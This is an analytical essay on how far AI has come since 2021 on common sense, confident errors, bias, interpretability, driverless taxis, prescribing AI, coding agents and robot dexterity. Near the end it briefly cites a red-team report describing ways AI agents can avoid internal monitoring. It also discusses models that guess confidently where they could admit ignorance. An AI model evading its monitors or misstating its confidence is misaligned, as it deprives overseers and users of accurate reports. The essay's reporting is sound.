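The evidence on common sense was weaker to begin with. Xiang Ren of the University of Southern California told Choi that the best model in his group's test had produced logically coherent sentences with slightly less than 32 percent accuracy. The test was almost certainly CommonGen, which Ren's group published in 2020. In it, a model has to write a sentence describing an everyday scene from a few words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "throw" and "catch". The best model scored 31.6 percent on a measure of how closely its sentences matched ones written by people, but people scored only 63.5 percent. The model therefore reached about half the human level, and did considerably better than the reported 32 percent accuracy suggests.

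Any leading chatbot can now write a sensible sentence about a dog and a frisbee. Ren's more general warning, that models learn shortcuts, has held up better. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, reports that language models tend to give the famous trick answer to a classic riddle about a doctor even when the riddle is rewritten so that the obvious answer is correct. Systems of the same generation were winning gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad. Brittleness and lapses of common sense persist, but a model's successes are now less useful for predicting where it will fail.

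### Confident errors

Samuel Kessler of the University of Oxford told Choi that AI systems "can be very certain even though they're very wrong". He wanted the systems to estimate their own confidence so that a person could take over when it was low. Some evidence already suggested that this could work. Moloud Abdar of Deakin University in Australia found that methods for quantifying uncertainty helped prevent overconfident diagnoses from images of skin cancer. In the experiment with the strange poses, Inception-v3 was typically less confident when it was wrong, although it also made many errors with high confidence.

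The simplest version of this skill for a language model is declining to answer when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of admitting ignorance, and calls this the "hallucination rate".

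The rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it had reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

A high rate does not necessarily mean many wrong answers. A model that knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on half of the other 10 gives five wrong answers, as does one that knows only 50 and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest. The rate matters most to someone who has asked a question beyond the model's knowledge and cannot check the reply.

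Argon's 4 percent suggests that confident guessing is avoidable in neural networks. Developers have had an incentive to tolerate it because most benchmarks, as The Yale Review points out, count only correct answers. A model that always guesses will therefore score at least as well as one that admits ignorance. This failure persists in some of the best models and has become rare in others, at least on factual questions. Kessler wanted a reliable estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, and declining to answer is still cruder than that.

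### Bias and unexplained decisions

Choi's example of bias was an American health-care algorithm that chose patients for intensive-care programmes. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer of Berkeley and his colleagues found that it routinely enrolled healthier white patients ahead of sicker black ones. The algorithm treated high medical costs as a sign of serious illness, but black patients had lower costs because they were less likely to receive care when they needed it. Obermeyer's group worked with the developer on a version that used other variables and was 84 percent less biased.

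More capable AI would not have prevented this, because the mistake was choosing to predict cost. A program that predicted costs perfectly would have passed over the same patients. The repair shows that developers can correct such a bias once someone finds it, but they have to look for it in each system, and the danger is as real in 2026 as in 2021.

Research on explaining AI decisions has moved to a different question. Anh Nguyen of Auburn University, who co-wrote the study of strange poses, had examined seven methods for showing which parts of an input led to a decision, such as whether a network recognised a matchstick by its flame or its wooden stick. He told Choi that many of the methods were "quite unstable" and could give a different explanation every time.

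Interpretability researchers now try to work out what the parts of a network do. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons mostly don't mix unrelated concepts. Many had thought they did, which would make them nearly impossible to read. He estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

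If these findings hold for other models, researchers have a much better starting point than they had in 2021. But a decision involves many neurons acting together, and knowing what each one does is not yet enough to reliably explain to a patient why a system flagged a possible cancer.

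## Does AI still work only with a person in the loop or where mistakes are cheap?

Many of the failures on Choi's list do little harm if a person catches them or if little depends on the result. Brooks built his essay on that observation, arguing that just about every successful deployment of AI either has a person in the loop or does little harm when it fails. Driverless taxis have since become an exception, because no person is in the loop for the decisions that can cause crashes. The rule still fits most other uses of AI where mistakes are serious, and it fits robots very well.

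### The rule and the forecast

Brooks took two examples from his own career. He cofounded iRobot, which began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. The Roomba had to be cheap, so it had very little AI, but the worst it could do was miss a patch of floor. iRobot also supplied robots that helped soldiers disable bombs. A failure could kill someone, so a soldier always supervised the robot. Advertising systems work without supervision because a badly chosen advertisement costs almost nothing. A search engine lists results, and the user skips the bad ones. Drivers using driver assistance have to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake.

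The subtitle's forecast, that AI "won't surpass human intelligence anytime soon", is a separate claim, because AI could surpass people at many things while companies still paid someone to check its work, and a machine with hardly any intelligence, such as the Roomba, can work alone. The essay barely argues for the forecast and gives it no date. Brooks had been more specific in 2018, predicting that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

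That prediction is about everyday understanding, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't count against it. But they are evidence against Brooks's stronger claim, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, that large language models "cannot reason at all". He meant that the models don't do what people do when they reason. But he also thought that calling what they do reasoning led people to mispredict how well the technology would work, and anyone relying on his description would have predicted the progress in mathematics very badly.

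### Cars without drivers

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car never needs a driver to take over within set limits, such as one city or good weather. Level 5 has no such limits, and nobody claims to have reached it.

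Brooks wrote in 2021 that the only self-driving systems on production cars were Level 2. This was nearly right, though Honda had released a Level 3 system for traffic jams on Japanese expressways that March, on only 100 leased cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was already carrying passengers around Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, and its February 2021 safety report covered that service, according to the online overview *Waymo Safety Methodology*. Waymo's cars were not for sale, so they didn't contradict Brooks's claim about production cars, but the claim left out the most obvious candidate for an exception to the rule.

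That exception is now much larger. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

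Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not reflect how today's cars perform. The comparison also has a gap, because an earlier version of Waymo's safety page used human crash rates on surface streets, while the company's worst trouble in 2026 came on freeways.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles declared the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026),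 in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, attributes this to the cars' handling of closed lanes and their failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo said the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its cars kept running on city streets.

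### The people behind the cars

A Waymo car can ask a remote assistant for help, but the car may reject the answer. Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The assistants do not steer the cars or watch them continuously.

Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request help from remote assistants, and all seven refused to answer, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, said the common belief was every few miles. Waymo's figures make that rate possible but a much higher one unlikely. With seventy assistants on duty at all times, they worked a total of 11,760 hours a week while the cars drove over four million miles, which left at most about ten seconds of assistance per mile. An assistant could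 therefore spend at most about 30 seconds on each request if a car needed help every three miles, or five seconds if it needed help every half mile.

Waymo has one assistant for every 43 cars, so nobody is secretly driving them. If a child runs into the road, the assistant is probably not looking, and even a message from an American centre typically takes 150 milliseconds to arrive, so the car has to brake by itself. Waymo therefore has neither of Brooks's expedients in situations where a mistake can kill. Brooks had written "just about every", which allows for exceptions, but Waymo is an exception in the field that he and many others had treated as the hardest test.

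Waymo's service still needs people to keep running. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, its cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Waymo had designed the cars to treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent requests for a human assistant to confirm. The requests piled up faster than the staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. It also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

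Assistants can also cause mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo had said that its cars could reject bad suggestions, but this car did not.

Brooks has had trouble scoring his predictions about driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers at places of their choosing in a major American city before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he would not count it as what the companies had promised, because it used remote staff. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count services with remote operators when scoring a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50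 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He still expected to be right. Waymo had 13 operating areas in November 2026 and would have to expand almost fourfold in about a year to prove him wrong.

### When does a person count?

Brooks later restated the rule as the second of his three laws. In this version, most successful uses of AI involve a human, "perhaps the person they are helping". He dropped the alternative condition that failures do little harm. A user who picks from search results and a hidden employee both count as a person in the loop.

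If any user or any employee who fixes things counts as a person in the loop, almost every product has one, and the definition is too broad to be of much use. Even a lift would qualify, because a passenger presses the button and a technician comes when it gets stuck. The 2021 essay's claim is more interesting if the person has to be able to stop a serious mistake before it does harm. The soldier with the bomb-disposal robot and an attentive driver with a Level 2 system can do that, but Waymo's assistants mostly can't.

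A trial in Utah reduces physician oversight of an AI in stages. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that the state had let an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. So from the 101st patient on, nobody is there to stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it, although a reviewer might notice that the AI keeps making the same mistake.

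But the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so most of its mistakes should be minor. The pilot relies on a person at the start and on low stakes later, as Brooks would have expected. An AI that started patients on blood thinners without a doctor would be an exception. Utah has moved partway toward that by letting another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, though renewing a prescription is easier than deciding on one.

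Software is harder to judge. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without needing supervision. A programmer may still read the result before using it, which satisfies even the strict version of the rule. This review is still useful. Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in the company's own comparison the following month.

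Reading a day's work takes time, however, and a reviewer who trusts the agent may only skim it. An agent can also do damage before there is anything to review. Companies therefore use automatic systems to monitor their agents, but these have gaps too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. If people check only what an automatic monitor flags, no person reviews what it misses.

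Brooks has recently emphasized a different safeguard, which he calls "boxing in", or limiting where a system may operate and what it may do. He predicted in 2025 that language models would need a lot of boxing in, and he praised coding assistants as an early success. Nolla's short list of treatments and California's freeway ban on Waymo are both examples. Boxing in explains more of the 2026 cases than having a person in the loop does, because it can make mistakes rarer or less serious when nobody is watching.

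### Why robots learned slowly

The special report's two robot articles described different obstacles. DeepMind had trouble collecting enough data, because at three seconds per attempt a robot would take about 95 years to pick up a cup a billion times. Mistakes also do more damage in robotics than in software. Chivers pointed out that an image-recognition system can get its first million images wrong without much harm, but a walking robot that falls over a thousand times will be badly dented. Catastrophic forgetting also made it harder to teach one robot several skills.

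The US Army's engineers worried more about trust. Evan Ackerman described RoMan, a robot that clears branches and other debris from roads. It could recognise objects with deep learning or with an older method that searched a database of three-dimensional models. The older method found only objects already in its database, but it needed just one model of each and coped better when an object was partly hidden. The engineers also wanted more predictable software to oversee the deep-learning parts and step in if they behaved strangely, the kind of constraint that Brooks later made a law.

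Researchers have since got around part of the data problem by using data from other sources. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) trained a network that had already learned from images and text on the web to produce robot movements as well. The resulting model succeeded at 62 percent of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot data.

Robots can also improve with practice. The startup Physical Intelligence reported in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) that its robots had folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. They used a vision-language-action model (VLA), the same general type as RT-2, and learned from demonstrations, their own attempts, and corrections by people who took control when something went wrong. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the robots' output and roughly halved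 their failures. Success rates on most tasks were above 90 percent. That is a big advance on 2021, but a robot that fails once in twenty attempts is acceptable only where failures do little harm, such as spilling coffee or folding a shirt badly.

### Brooks on robot hands

Brooks thinks that humanoids, the most fashionable robots, are learning from the wrong data. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train them largely on videos of people using their hands. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he objected that video leaves out touch and force. He described an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including around 1,000 at the tip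 of each finger.

Brooks's argument also rests on the history of deep learning. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from data that engineers had first put into a helpful form, though they seem to have learned everything from raw data. Engineers split sound into frequency bands, built networks that detect the same pattern anywhere in an image, and broke text into common fragments. Much of this drew on technologies for sending speech, pictures and writing over long distances. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so he doubts that anyone knows what form the data for dexterity should take.

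The history is weaker evidence than he suggests. Newer image networks have much less of this built-in structure and do at least as well when they have enough data. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, although she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm. Touch may be necessary more for speed and reliability than for doing the task at all. Being slow and unreliable would still be a serious problem for a factory robot.

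Brooks predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has a commercial interest in the question because his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers if humanoids will soon take over. But some humanoid makers agree with him about the present. His January 2026 scorecard quotes Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, who said his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". Brooks did see progress in suction grippers, which had become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles.

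In July 2026 he wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. He also had not seen a convincing demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van to a front door. He had once thought a laboratory demonstration of such a delivery possible from 2025, which was too optimistic. The robots that already deliver food need someone to load them, a customer to unload them and a remote operator for emergencies. According to his January scorecard, humanoid companies' plans to put robots in customers' homes all involved a person operating the robot remotely.
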